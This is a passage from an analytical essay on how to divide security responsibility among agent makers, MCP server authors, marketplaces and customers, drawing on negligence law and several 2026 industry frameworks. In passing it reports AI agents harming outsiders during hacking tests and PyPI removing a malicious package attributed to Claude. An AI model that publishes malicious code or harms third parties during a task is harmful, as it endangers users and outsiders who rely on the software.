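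Making one party pay for every failure doesn't work when the system needs every party to do its part. The others would be fully compensated for any failure, so they would have no reason to do theirs. Varian shows that a negligence rule can work instead. A court sets a standard of care, and a party that falls below it pays for the failure. He also cites the legal economist Steven Shavell's point that Calabresi's least-cost-avoider rule is correct only in rather special circumstances. The rule is therefore a good guide to who should supply a sandbox, but a poor one for a chain in which a marketplace, an agent and a code host must each do something different.

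When one party's effort can replace another's, a party that moves first can sometimes commit to doing nothing and leave the work to the next. Varian finds that security is then the same as or lower than when everyone chooses at once. A published disclaimer can have this effect. The MCP project left isolation to others before most application developers had started writing code, so those developers had to protect their users or leave them exposed. In Varian's model, the second party sees the gap and responds if security is worth enough to it, but many of the teams in OX's study evidently didn't notice the gap.

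### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a safe default would break legitimate tools. npm and PyTorch both tightened a default after years of leaving the risk to users. This is only moderate evidence that agent makers could do the same, because limits on access would probably disrupt more of the tools agents use. Codex's default sandbox is a closer comparison, since developers do real work inside it, but it doesn't cover the MCP servers in dispute.

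The best evidence on the other side is Maloyan and Namiot's test, in which agents completed far fewer tasks when servers were strictly separated. But the test restricted the flow of data between servers, which is different from limiting a PDF reader to one folder. None of the cases tests that limit directly. A host's maker could learn a good deal by running popular servers in a sandbox and counting how many stop working.

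People also disagree about whether several parties can share a duty without each relying on the others. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues that adding backups can make a system less reliable, because people who know that a colleague can do the same job may put in less effort. The hacking tests support this worry most strongly, since both Anthropic and Irregular could have checked the internet connection, and outsiders were harmed. Plugin4Shell supports dividing the work clearly, since Anthropic and OpenAI each had an obvious place in their own product to add the missing check.

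A second safeguard can still help if its operator doesn't rely on the first. PyPI removed Claude's malicious package in less than an hour because it scans packages no matter who publishes them. Abolishing overlapping checks just to have a single responsible party would therefore be a mistake. The danger is greater when two parties have the same duty and neither has to show the other that it did the work.

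The remaining dispute is about volunteers. Box argues that security work on shared software doesn't get done unless somebody pays for it. It wants companies to budget for listing, evaluating and monitoring the skills and servers they depend on. That money would fund the companies' own checks but wouldn't pay the volunteers who maintain the tools. Box reports that in March 2026 the security company HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws, because AI was finding flaws faster than people could repair them. The MCP Registry's working group is small, which is good evidence that some maintainers couldn't review every submission by hand.

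Money may not be enough, though. SecureWorld notes that npm took seven years to offer two-factor authentication, did not require it for top packages until 2022, and revoked its older type of access token only in December 2025. Companies, not volunteers, ran npm for most of that time. The argument about volunteers is strongest for a person who publishes a free PDF reader alone, and much weaker for MCP's SDKs, because large companies build products on them and could pay for the work.

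### Proposals from 2026 for dividing the duty

An article in Security Boulevard proposes dividing responsibility between vendors and customers, as cloud companies do. For a standalone chatbot, the vendor would secure the service, and the customer would control access and the data entered. For products with plugins, vendors would enforce sandboxing and permissions, while customers would vet the extensions they add. An organisation that builds its own agent on a model would be responsible for the agent's design. The proposal sensibly gives vendors and customers different tasks, but vetting extensions would be difficult for an individual or a small firm.

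CoSAI's plan assigns one accountable party to each activity, and as an agent gains autonomy, it moves responsibility from users to application developers and the providers of agent platforms. This fits the evidence on approval prompts, because users can't supervise actions that the agent no longer shows them. CoSAI gives the example of an agent that negotiates with suppliers for a financial firm. The platform's provider would be accountable for the software that coordinates the agent, the developer for the limits on what the agent can accept, and the firm for setting the business rules and deciding when a person must step in.

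CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) argues that without named owners, teams respond to an incident by blaming one another. For more autonomous agents, CoSAI wants contracts that name the accountable party, a documented way to intervene, and evidence that each party has done its work. Anthropic, Meta, Cisco and IBM were among the contributors. CoSAI says the paper doesn't necessarily represent the views of all its members, so Anthropic's participation doesn't commit the company to sandboxing local servers.

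The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published another proposal, the *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*, on 22 June 2026. It builds on an earlier model that divides 247 control objectives among five roles: cloud provider, model provider, provider of orchestrated services, application provider and customer. The association considers the earlier model insufficient for agents, which can delegate work to other agents, keep memories between tasks and use tools from several organisations. The earlier model has no specific role for marketplaces or tool authors.

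These proposals are voluntary. Axios expects lawsuits under existing laws to be one of the main routes to compensation in the United States in the near term, because federal AI legislation is moving slowly. In those lawsuits, a court that applies a negligence rule needs a standard of care, and a victim could cite CoSAI's framework as evidence that the industry already expected agent platforms to provide a sandbox.
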